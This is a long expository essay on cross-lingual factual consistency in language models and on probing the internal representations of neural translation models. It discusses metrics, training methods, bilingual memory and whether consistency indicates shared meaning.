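A model that gets 100 claims right in English and 80 of those right in Korean scores 80 per cent, no matter how many claims it gets wrong in both languages. The drawback is that the score also ignores claims the model gets right only in Korean.

Single answers can be unrepresentative as well, which was the reason for the baseline in the GPT-3.5 study. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports a test that took ten answers at each of two levels of randomness and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance,

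√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)),

where p and q are an answer's shares in the two languages, m is their average, and the sums run over all the answers. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the languages have no answers in common. If a model always answers "Rabat" in English, but in German answers "Rabat" half the time and "Marrakesh" the other half, the distance is about 0.56. Comparing one answer from each language would show either perfect agreement or none. The four open models in the test, including Llama 4 Maverick, were all unstable across languages.

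Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, also use repeated answers. They take the answers a model gives in one language and find which of them appears most often in the other languages. The score is that answer's share of all the answers in those other languages. They test models on mathematical problems, whose numerical answers are easy to compare. Longer answers are harder to compare, so *Found in Translation* (2025) first translated them all into English. Human raters gave these translations an average of 4.26 out of 5 for preserving the information.

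*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models recall more everyday facts, but that several with more than 20 billion parameters still do noticeably better in some languages than in others. The most accurate models are not necessarily the most consistent. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages, and the method that most improved accuracy on questions like those in training was not the one that most improved consistency.

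### Separating consistency from accuracy

A model can become more consistent across languages just by becoming more accurate. Suppose it answers two-option questions correctly 90 per cent of the time in each of two languages, and its mistakes in one are independent of its mistakes in the other. Its answers will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. If its accuracy in both languages rises to 95 per cent, they will match 90.5 per cent of the time, even though its mistakes are still independent.

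Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, developed a way to subtract this effect. They compared methods of prompting rather than different models, but the calculation would work for models too. They sorted pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. Within each group, they measured how often the two answers agreed under the old method. They then worked out how consistent the new method would be if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

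expected consistency = Σ P_old(agree | group) × P_new(group).

An invented example shows how this works.

| Group | Share of pairs, old method (%) | Agreement within the group, old method (%) | Share of pairs, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 95 | 60 |
| One right | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The old method's consistency is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 48.5 per cent. With the new group sizes and the old rates of agreement, it would be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 64 per cent. If the new method's actual consistency is 70 per cent, greater accuracy explains 15.5 points of the improvement, and the other six points are unexplained.

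In the old method, the model answered each question in the language of the question, and 49.8 per cent of the pairs agreed. In the new one, it worked through the question separately in each of a fixed set of languages and gave the most common answer, which raised consistency to 74.1 per cent. Higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1 per cent, so accuracy doesn't account for the other six points. A simpler method, in which the model chose one language to work in, reached 70.8 per cent, compared with the 66.4 per cent expected from accuracy alone.

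Diskind and colleagues checked the difference with two standard statistical methods. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the old and new methods within each of the three groups and then pools the comparisons. It showed that chance was a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). They also fitted the model

log(odds of agreement) = β₀ + β₁ × [one right] + β₂ × [both right] + β₃ × [new method],

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. With correctness held constant in this way, β₃ was 0.89 for the method with the fixed set of languages. This means that the new method multiplied the odds of agreement by e^0.89, or about 2.4.

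Another language model judged which answers were correct and which agreed. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 of its judgements by hand and found that it judged correctness properly. But a stricter judge would change the sizes of the groups and could change the rates of agreement within them.

Most of the six points should come from pairs in which both answers were wrong, because two right answers almost always agree and a right answer almost never matches a wrong one. The new method therefore seems to have made the model give the same wrong answer in different languages more often. This would be expected, because whether the question is in Japanese or Italian, the model works through it in the same fixed set of languages and takes the most common result, so both final answers come from much the same set of attempts.

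## Whether consistency across languages is evidence of meaning

When a model gives the same answer in Japanese and Italian, it is tempting to conclude that it understood the same question twice. The argument from consistency to meaning goes like this:

1. The system responds alike to sentences that are translations of each other.
2. Surface similarity between the languages doesn't explain this.
3. The best explanation is a shared internal state that stands for the content of the sentences.
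4. A state like that represents meaning.
5. So the system represents meaning.

Ohmer and colleagues defend the weaker claim that consistency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Drawing on Frege and Wittgenstein, they reason that expressions with the same meaning are anchored in the same part of the world, so a model that understands how language relates to the world should respond to them consistently. But even a perfectly consistent model "could be mastering each form independently", so in their view the tests mainly provide evidence against understanding.

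### The economy argument

The main reason to expect a shared state is that it avoids duplication. A system that translates between 100 languages by separate mappings needs one from each language into each of the other 99, or 9,900 in total. With a shared state, it needs only 100 mappings into the state and 100 out of it. Adding another language takes 200 new mappings in the first design and two in the second. Similarly, a model with a shared state can store a writer's birth year once instead of once for each language. A network has a limited number of parameters, so one would expect training to produce the design that needs fewer.

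Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested this under conditions ideal for sharing between languages. They gave every word piece in an English vocabulary a duplicate symbol, then wrote each passage of their training text in either the originals or the duplicates. The second "language" is therefore English in cipher, with identical grammar and meaning.

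A small model trained on equal amounts of text in a language and its duplicate still represented the two separately. The vectors for word pieces and their duplicates had an average similarity of 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The model also predicted text slightly worse than one trained on half as much text in a single language. Like some of the models trained on artificial languages, it performed equally well in both languages while sharing almost nothing between them.

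Sharing appeared when one language dominated. With 90 per cent of the text in one version, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the model predicted the rarer version as well as a single-language model would have with twice as much text. Training on ten equally common versions also improved predictions, presumably because the model lacked the capacity to represent them separately. For real English and French the benefits were smaller, and Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that a dominant language made the internal states more alike. These models had at most about 300 million parameters, so the results may not hold for current ones. But they suggest that the economy argument is weak for two languages and stronger for most large language models, which are trained on many languages but mainly on English.

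Even then, a system could use English words as its shared state, with 99 steps into English and 99 out of it. That is 198 steps, two fewer than the 200 needed with a language-neutral state, so the number of steps is no reason to expect the shared state to represent meaning.

### How much an agreement should count

Consistency is evidence of a shared state only to the extent that it is more probable with one than without one. If M is the hypothesis that the model has a shared state for the content, and C is the observed consistency, then

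odds of M after the test = odds of M before × P(C | M) / P(C | not M).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model answers a question in English and Korean. Before the test, we think the model is as likely to have a shared state for the content as to have learned the two languages separately. We also assume that its chance of being right in English is the same in both cases.

| English answer | Korean answer | Probability with a shared state | Probability with separate learning | Ratio | Probability of a shared state afterwards |
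|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Right | Different | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Wrong | Same | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| Wrong | Different | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

If a model gives the same correct answer in two languages, that is very weak evidence that the languages share a representation of meaning, because a model that learned the fact separately in each language would also agree. A system that is always correct is always consistent, however it works internally. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence, since separate learning would have to produce the same error twice.

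Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was always more consistent on questions it got right in English than on those it got wrong. Some of this gap is due to randomness, because the model's answers also varied more on the questions it got wrong when the same question was repeated. But the gap was larger between different versions of a question than between repetitions of the same one, so they concluded that the model worked out many of its answers separately for each version.

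Shared mistakes can have other causes, though. People in many countries believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model could learn this error separately from English and Korean texts. A model that favours option A or the answer "no" will also make the same mistakes in every language. If separate learning is unlikely but another explanation, such as this bias, makes the agreement just as probable as a shared state for content does, the ratio for those two is 1 and the agreement isn't evidence for either over the other.

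### Other explanations of consistency

Consistency could also come from surface similarity between languages. Ohmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza, in which models were more consistent between languages that share more word pieces. A name spelled the same way in Spanish and Italian could link the two languages even if the model had no internal state representing the person. More recent evidence gives the argument more support. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports an experiment in which models saw solved examples in one language and then a problem in another. How well this worked depended much more on how similarly the model's internal states were arranged for the two languages than on how similar the languages are, although the strength of the effect varied with the task and the model.

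Similar arrangements of internal states don't show that two languages share a state. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language from scratch. Their internal states for matching content were arranged in partly the same way, and the similarity increased as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It was close to zero when the content didn't match. Because the networks were separate, this similarity can't have come from a shared state. A single network could likewise contain two similar arrangements, one for each language, that never interact.

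Even if a system has a shared state and uses it, that state may not represent what the sentences are about. For example, a program could replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "The dog sleeps" becomes "Uif eph tmffqt". Reversing the replacement recovers the original, so the cipher passes every round-trip test. If we add 98 more ciphers and connect all 99 through the plain text, the program has a shared state, needs only 198 encoding and decoding steps, and is perfectly consistent. But it would process a nonsense string like "Xqz bbk" in the same way, so at most it represents letters, not dogs.

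A defender can reply that real languages are not ciphers of each other. No letter-by-letter rule will translate "bank" into Chinese or choose between "il" and "elle" for a trophy. This is a good reply, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on how difficult the sentences are, and consistency on sentences that a word list could translate adds very little.

A system that first translated everything into English words would also be consistent across languages, and experiments on internal states suggest that some language models do something like this. Words in other languages would then be linked to whatever the model associates with the English words, which might be rich conceptual roles or very little. So this possibility weakens the case for a language-neutral state more than the case for meaning.

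Researchers can also test whether a system represents meaning by using distinctions that English leaves out. The Spanish "Mi amiga llegó tarde" and the French "Mon amie est arrivée en retard" both show that the friend who arrived late is a woman, while "My friend arrived late" does not. If a model kept only the English words, it would have to guess the friend's sex. A model that always guessed "a man" would give consistent answers for the Spanish and French sentences, but both answers would be wrong.

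### Training a model to be consistent

Engineers can also train models directly for consistency. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts by comparing two probability distributions over a model's answers. The first comes from asking the model a question in another language, such as Swahili. The second comes from translating the question into English, having the model answer in English, and translating the answer back. The model is consistent if the two distributions match.

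Their training objective penalises two things, divergence from the round trip and divergence from the original model. The second penalty keeps the model from forgetting everything else. Liu and colleagues prove that the best compromise is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × p_round(answer)^β,

where p_old is the original model's probability, p_round is the probability from the round trip, and β sets how much the other language counts. The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

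In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra 80 per cent and Sydney 20 per cent in English, but 30 and 70 per cent in Swahili. With β = 1 in both languages, Canberra gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and Sydney gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. After rescaling, both languages give Canberra 63 per cent. Canberra scores higher because the model was more confident of Canberra in English than of Sydney in Swahili. If the reverse had been true, both languages would have favoured Sydney, the wrong answer.

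Since the target is known, the practical version of the method adjusts the model's scores on translated questions towards it, without needing the correct answers. Accuracy often rises anyway, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model's confidence. They found that Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, spread its probability more widely over the options when it was wrong, so the right answer tends to have the highest probability when the distributions are mixed.

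The settings also control which language's answers change more. With equal weights, accuracy fell by 4.8 points in English and rose by 2.3 in Swahili. When the weights pushed Swahili answers towards the English ones much more strongly than the reverse, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and stayed about the same in English. With these weights, the training changed 54 per cent of the Swahili answers and 19 per cent of the English ones.

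This objective doesn't refer to internal states, so a network could satisfy it either by developing a shared state for the content or by adjusting its final answers in each language until they match. The results so far mostly suggest the second. Liu and colleagues did find that training on 390 high-school microeconomics questions also raised consistency on anatomy and mathematics by about 11 points, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But all the questions were multiple-choice and came from the same benchmark.

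In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the first study, changed the format as well. They trained three models to complete factual sentences consistently, then tested them on multiple-choice questions, where consistency barely changed. When both the training and the test used lettered options, consistency rose by 4 to 7 points, still less than the 7 to 12 points gained by training on the same kind of question as the test. A general shared state for content should help whether the answer is a word or a letter. The training may still have created such a state, but the models may have lost its benefit when they had to convert content into letters. Checking this would require examining the models' internal states.

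The same study shows that a model's consistency score can rise while its accuracy falls. One method, INCLINE, shifts a model's internal states for other languages towards those for English without changing its parameters. After the researchers fitted it on factual sentences and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the consistency of one model, Aya, rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25 per cent, the level of random guessing among four options. Aya had begun to pick nearly the same letters regardless of the question.

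### When translations should get different answers

The reverse argument treats inconsistency as evidence that a model doesn't represent meaning. If a model answers two questions differently, it must not understand what they have in common. This is what Ohmer and colleagues mean by "negative evidence", and the argument holds only if the two questions deserve the same answer.

Qi and colleagues give the example "Should I leave a tip after dining at a restaurant?" The usual answer is yes for someone who asks in English and no for someone who asks in Japanese. The English and Japanese questions are good translations of each other, but neither names a country, and the language is a clue to which country the person means. A model that gives different answers may have understood the situation better than one that gives the same answer twice. If the question names the country, the answer should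 not depend on the language, so a model that says in English that diners in Japan should tip and denies it in Japanese has given at least one wrong answer.

Many medical questions can have different good answers in different languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. American doctors combine a bone scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries has a calculator that uses around 50 more variables. A question about who needs treatment could therefore have different good answers in English and German, but a question about how a drug works should have the same answer in both. Bui and colleagues know of no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question, and most medical benchmarks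 use one translated set of answers and count every deviation as an error.

They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers to medical questions should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture of the language. About 54 per cent of the medical professionals and 61 per cent of the language-technology researchers preferred consistency, but only 19 per cent of the anthropologists did. Respondents had to choose between two general positions, so the survey can't show what they would say about a particular question. The language of a question also often doesn't show where it comes from, since a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a patient in Buenos Aires.

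Liu and colleagues warn that consistency training could erase differences of this kind. Qi and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy on culture-dependent questions with fixed options, but when the models wrote their own answers, accuracy in languages other than English sometimes fell, by up to 4.3 points.

### Information that a model fails to express

Some inconsistent answers are mistakes, but a model can make them even when it has the right information. *Fair Fact-Checking* tests eight models on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. The score is the chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The answers from Llama-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Yet a probe trained on the model's internal states for the same Arabic claims scored 0.871.

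The study gives a toy example of how this can happen, here reduced to two dimensions. In English, the states for true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and those for false claims at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The part of the model that gives the verdict uses only the first number, which separates true claims from false ones perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates them, but the first is 4 or 6 in both cases, so the verdict can't distinguish true from false. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and then rotating a quarter turn clockwise moves the four Arabic points exactly onto the English ones.

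The researchers applied the same kind of correction to real models, using a shift and a rotation at up to three layers. They computed the rotation from translated pairs of claims, much as one computes W for two sets of word vectors. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Rotations computed from wrongly paired claims made the models much worse, so disturbing the states is not enough to produce the improvement. Mistral-7B improved less in Arabic, from 0.585 to 0.674.

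Across the eight models, English was ahead of the other languages by an average of 0.046. Slightly more than half of this gap came from weaker information in the internal states, and the rest came from the models not using the information that was there. The probe alone would be modest evidence, because the researchers trained it on labelled claims and it might have found a pattern that the model never uses. The rotation is stronger evidence, because the model's own remaining layers produced better verdicts after it was applied.

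This weakens the reverse argument but doesn't refute it. If information counts as a representation only when the model uses it, then the uncorrected Llama-3B may not have represented the truth of the Arabic claims for the purpose of judging them, even though it had the information. Its inconsistency is much better evidence of how the model gets from its internal state to an answer than of what that state contains.

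### Comparison with bilingual people

People who speak two languages are not perfectly consistent across them either, and nobody infers from this that they don't understand what they learned. In *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2025) mention that one of them can easily recall a childhood phone number in Romanian but struggles in English, and that another can recite the multiplication table in Spanish but not in English. Experiments have found the same pattern. Mandarin-English bilinguals answered general-knowledge questions faster and more accurately in the language in which they had learned the answer. When asked to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance, they could think of the Statue of Liberty or a statue of Mao. Students equally good in English and Spanish also remembered biology, chemistry,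 history and mythology better in the language of the lesson.

Ohmer and colleagues contrast models with bilingual people. They say research indicates that bilinguals store words separately for each language but use shared meanings. They took GPT-3.5's inconsistency across languages as a sign that it lacked shared meanings. Part of their evidence was that it answered questions about Dutch writers better in Dutch. But this doesn't distinguish the model from people, since bilinguals also do better when the language of the question matches the topic.

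Other differences between people and GPT-3.5 are more informative. The effect in people is stronger for questions with many good answers, such as naming four lakes, than for questions with one, such as naming the capital of Illinois. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent even when there was only one answer. A person who can't retrieve a phone number in English usually notices the failure, whereas GPT-3.5 named a different skier. Ohmer and colleagues add that children accept two names for an object more readily if the names come from different languages, while the model was, if anything, more consistent between English paraphrases than between translations. But accepting a name and repeating an answer are different tasks, so this comparison is loose.

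The mistakes people make across languages are a better model for what to look for. In one common memory experiment, participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later claim to remember "sleep", which was not on the list. *False memory in between-language conditions* reviews versions in which bilinguals study the list in one language and take the test in the other. In the first published version, with 74 Japanese students, false memories occurred in both directions. The students had not seen the word in either language, so the error must come from something that connects the two languages, most plausibly the meanings of the listed words.

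### Results that would be strong evidence

By the same reasoning, a result is strong evidence that a translation system or language model represents meaning if it would be improbable under rival explanations. Perfect round-trip translations are not strong evidence, because a cipher can also produce them. Neither is agreement across languages on well-known facts, which a model could have learned separately in each language, or agreement in a format where engineers trained the model to agree. An unusual mistake that recurs in many languages is better evidence, unless it is a common error among people or results from a bias toward one option.

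An even better test would use new information. Researchers could train a model on texts about an invented island, written only in Finnish, which say that the island's one ferry leaves on Mondays and takes nine hours. They could then ask in Korean whether someone who boards the ferry at noon can attend a dinner on the island at seven that evening. The model would have to infer the answer from the Finnish texts, because they don't state it and no Korean text mentions the island. If the model answered such questions correctly in dozens of languages, in free text as well as with lettered options, separate learning and matched outputs would be poor explanations. The result would be good evidence of a shared state with a conceptual role, even if that state consisted of English words. Asking about details that English leaves out, such as the sex of a friend on the ferry, would help to show whether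 it did. The test would leave the question of reference open, because the island is invented and the model would know of it only from text.

Failure on this test would be weaker evidence than success. A model might store the ferry's timetable in a form it can retrieve only when asked in Finnish, as people do with phone numbers, or it might retrieve the timetable when asked in Korean but fail to express it. Failure would count against a shared state only if it persisted even when the Korean question named the island and repeated the relevant facts, and even after a correction like the rotation for Arabic.

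## Probing the internal states of dedicated translation models

A dedicated translation model can't answer questions about a text, so researchers have to examine its internal vectors to learn what it represents. Most of the models examined so far date from 2016 to 2022, so the results may not hold for current systems.

### From source vectors to target words

The first successful neural translation models were recurrent networks. The encoder goes through the source sentence token by token, usually in both directions, and updates a running state, so every token gets a vector that also reflects its neighbours. To choose each target word, the model gives every source token j a relevance score sⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' vectors h:

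wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

c = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ

Engineers call c the context vector. Suppose a model is translating "The farmer praises the horse" into French and has written "Le fermier félicite le". If "horse" scores 3 and the other four words score 0, "horse" gets a weight of 0.83 and the others about 0.04 each, so c is mostly the vector for "horse". The decoder combines c with its own running state and the last word it wrote to compute a probability for every possible next word, and "cheval" should get the highest.

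Cífka and Bojar (2018) point out in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* that attention removed the single vector in which earlier networks had to store the whole sentence. Models with attention instead represent a sentence as a list of vectors that grows with its length, so anyone comparing two languages has to decide how to compare lists of different lengths.

### Google's multilingual system

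Most early neural systems handled one pair of languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several pairs at once. The only change they needed was a marker at the start of each source sentence that named the target language. They then asked for a pair the network had never been trained on, which researchers call zero-shot translation. These are the scores for Portuguese into Spanish:

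| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Portuguese–Spanish sentence pairs | 31.5 |
| Two models, translating through English | 30.9 |
| Zero-shot, trained in both directions between English and each language | 24.8 |
| Zero-shot, trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish | 21.6 |

In the last case, the network had previously produced Spanish only from English sentences, so it must have used the Portuguese vectors in roughly the way it had learned to use the English ones. This is better evidence that the network uses a shared state than similar vectors alone would be, because the translation depended on that state.

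Portuguese and Spanish are an easy pair, though, with many similar words and much the same grammar. For Spanish into Japanese, zero-shot translation scored 9.1, about half of the 18.0 the system scored when it translated through English. For both pairs, going through an English sentence worked better than relying on whatever the network's states had in common.

The claim about an interlingua came from a visualization of a model's context vectors. Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, and had the model translate each version into the other two languages. The model had been trained to translate Japanese and Korean only to and from English. The 444 translations produced 9,978 context vectors, which the researchers projected into three dimensions. The vectors from translations of the same sentence mostly formed one cluster, whatever the languages.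 Johnson and colleagues wrote that their analysis "hints at a universal interlingua representation".

The picture is weaker evidence that the model represents meaning than it appears, because a sentence about the stratosphere could form its own cluster based on its topic alone. A harder test would use "The farmer praises the horse" and "The horse praises the farmer" in all three languages and check whether the two sentences form separate clusters.

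Another model, trained from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, had no single internal state shared by all its languages. The vectors for many of its zero-shot translations lay in a separate region, and these translations tended to have lower BLEU scores. The further a zero-shot translation's vectors were from those of an ordinary translation of the same sentence, the worse it usually was (a correlation of −0.42), as one would expect if the decoder relied on what the states had in common.

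### How much the languages share

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, compared how a Google model for 103 languages represents each of them. They ran about 3,000 sentences through the model in every language and averaged each sentence's vectors. For each pair of languages, they found the linear transformations that made the two sets of vectors correlate most strongly, and used the average correlation as the measure of similarity. If one language's vectors were an exact rotation of another's, the pair would get a perfect score, so the method measures whether two languages' states are arranged similarly, not whether they are the same.

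The model's representations of the languages grouped by family. Those of Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language in different alphabets, were each other's closest neighbours from the first layer on. In higher encoder layers, the grouping depended less on alphabet and more on family. When the target was English, the representations of the source languages became more alike from layer to layer, but even in the top layer they were "far from perfectly aligned".

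The vectors for the same English sentences differed according to the language the model was translating them into, and the difference grew towards the top of the encoder. This is more direct evidence against an interlingua, which should be the same whatever the target language. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) mentions a 2020 study that also found that translation into the target language starts in the encoder.

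*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) complains that the earlier studies never quantified these effects for each language. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, has since put numbers on them for single words, using a version of Meta's NLLB-200 model from 2022. The test covered 101 basic concepts, such as water and night, in 135 languages. Mathewson split each word's vector into four parts:

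vector = overall average + concept + language + remainder

In the vector for "uisce", the Irish word for water, the concept part is what the words for water share across languages, and the language part is what the Irish words share. When the model received each word alone, concepts accounted for 45 per cent of the variation, languages for 26 per cent and the remainder for 30 per cent. When each word was placed in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the figures were 64, 4 and 32 per cent, but the identical English words around it had made the vectors more alike.

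Spelling doesn't explain why translations have similar vectors. Among 92 languages that use the Latin alphabet, similar spelling accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation between concepts in how closely their vectors agreed. Agreement was highest for "night" (0.91 on a scale up to 1) and lowest for "louse" (0.12). It was also low for "bark" and "lie", which each have two unrelated meanings in English. These results are good evidence for the lowest claim on the ladder, that translations produce similar internal states, at least for common words. Mathewson's measurements don't show what the decoder does with the shared part.

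### Building in a shared state

Engineers can also force languages to share a state, as the designers of hand-built interlinguas did. In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) gave six languages separate encoders and decoders, connected by one shared layer. This layer turned every sentence into exactly 50 vectors, and the decoders received nothing else.

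At first this did not produce an interlingua. All the training pairs included English, so English sentences went only to the other languages' decoders, and all other sentences went only to the English decoder. Training did not reward the model for giving a German sentence and its English translation the same vectors. Zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored less than 1 on BLEU. Zero-shot translation became possible once Lu and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce sentences in the language they were written in, which made every encoder work with an additional decoder. Languages can therefore all pass through the same layer without sharing a representation there.

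The model with the shared layer had lower BLEU scores than separate models for each language pair in four of ten directions, by up to about one point, and higher scores in the other six, by up to two. English to French fell the most, while scores for Russian and Finnish rose. Lu and colleagues suspected that the losses came from training on all pairs equally often, regardless of how much text each had, rather than from the shared layer.

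They also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative English reviews of restaurants and shops, using the reviews' shared vectors, and then applied it to French reviews. It was right 91.1 per cent of the time, but 88.5 per cent of the French reviews were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have done nearly as well.

Cífka and Bojar found a clearer drop in translation quality in models that each translated from English into one other language. When they made every sentence pass through a fixed-size state, the best BLEU score fell from 36.2 to 34.8 for German and from 22.2 to 18.4 for Czech. They then tested these states on other tasks, such as recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence implies another, and found that the states of models that translated better tended to do worse.

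Good translation may still be compatible with representing meaning. A translator should usually render "The farmer praises the horse" and "The horse is praised by the farmer" differently, so distinguishing them helps a translation model, whereas a paraphrase test gives higher scores when their states are similar. The loss of quality also came from limiting the size of the state, since these models shared nothing between source languages.

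### What a probe can read

Similarity scores don't show what information the vectors contain. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, investigated this by probing, in three steps:

1. Train a translation model in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Run new sentences through it and record the vector for each word.
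3. Train a simple classifier to predict a label, such as "noun", from the vector alone, and test it on sentences it has not seen.

For each label, the classifier multiplies the vector's numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. The classifier is deliberately weak, so it can be accurate only if the translation model has already done most of the processing. To label a relation between two words, it takes both words' vectors. In "Obama receives Netanyahu", it should label Obama as the one who acts and Netanyahu as the one affected.

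The table gives results for recurrent models that translated English sentences into German. The baseline assigns each word, or pair of words, the label it had most often in the training data.

| What the probe predicts | Baseline (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, such as noun or verb | 90.1 | 95.8 |
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 67.1 | 93.4 |
| Semantic class, such as person, place or event | 84.2 | 93.4 |
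| Semantic relation, such as who acts or where | 57.3 | 81.5 |

The study's running text gives slightly lower figures for the two semantic tasks, 91.4 and 80 per cent.

In models with four layers, the probe predicted word endings and parts of speech best from the first layer, and relations between words usually best from the third or fourth. The higher layers helped most when the related words were far apart. For semantic classes, the probe scored less than one point higher on the fourth layer than on the first, but some of the improvements are informative. For example, in "they would not sign and insisted on changes", the probe on the first layer classified "and" as joining two words, while the probe on the fourth correctly classified it as joining clauses.

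Belinkov and colleagues also tested whether the information came from learning to translate. In a network with random weights, probes did worse on the higher layers than on the first. A network trained to copy English sentences did so almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, but a probe on its top layer identified only about 80 per cent of grammatical relations, compared with 88 per cent for the translation models. Learning to translate apparently leads a network to encode how words are related, which it doesn't need to do to copy them.

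That still doesn't decide between meaning and surface mapping. The small English–Irish program also has to identify the subject and object, and it contains no information about farmers or horses. Paired grammar rules may need even semantic relations of this kind. Spanish, for example, makes the person who likes something an indirect object. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers gave the probe the two related words and it only had to classify the relation.

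### Unused information and overeager classifiers

The main objection to probing is that a network may never use the information a probe finds. Belinkov and colleagues accept this and describe their evidence as correlational. They cite a 2019 study in which Anthony Bau and colleagues changed individual numbers inside translation models and checked the effect on the output. Bau and colleagues could alter the tense of a translation fairly reliably, but had less success with gender and grammatical number. Such experiments have since become common with large language models.

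A probe's success may also be due to the probe itself. With enough training examples, a classifier could learn that "horse" is a noun simply by recognising the vector for "horse". In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks to detect this. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "horse" might always be 7 and "farmer" always 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

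selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

Suppose a simple probe gets 95 per cent of real labels and 60 per cent of arbitrary ones right, while a more powerful probe gets 96 and 90 per cent right, respectively. The second is slightly more accurate on real labels, but its selectivity is 6 points rather than 35, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes had low selectivity on the language model ELMo.

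Belinkov and colleagues didn't use control tasks, but their baseline partly serves the same purpose. A probe that had only memorised each word's usual label would score about the same as the baseline. Their part-of-speech probe scored 5.7 points higher, so most of that gain must come from something else, such as context or similarities between words.

An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Probing shows that the vectors carry information about word classes and many relations between words. There is much less evidence that the system uses the information in its vectors. That evidence consists of the changes to tense and the zero-shot translations, and the latter show that the decoder used something common to two languages, but not what it was.

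It is hard to show that a network can misrepresent a sentence, because when a probe's label is counted wrong, the fault may lie with the probe, the network or the people who labelled the data. In a sentence about technology that "captures and stores carbon emissions", "and" is officially labelled as joining two words. The probe on the fourth layer labelled it as joining clauses and was counted wrong, though Belinkov and colleagues think it was probably right. It would be better evidence of misrepresentation if, for a sentence about a farmer praising a horse, the probe identified the horse as the one praising and the translation made the same mistake.

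### Pieces without meaning

All these labels belong to whole words, but most translation models don't process whole words. A model can store vectors for only about 50,000 items, while a single Turkish verb has over a million forms. Engineers therefore use a program to cut rarer words into pieces. Balashov (2022), in *The boundaries of meaning*, explains a common method with a tiny collection of text that contains "low" five times, "lowest" twice, "newer" six times, "wider" three times and "new" twice. The program starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. "E" and "r" occur together nine times, so "er" becomes a piece, and "low" becomes one a few steps later. The program then cuts "lower", which was not in the collection, into "low" and "er".

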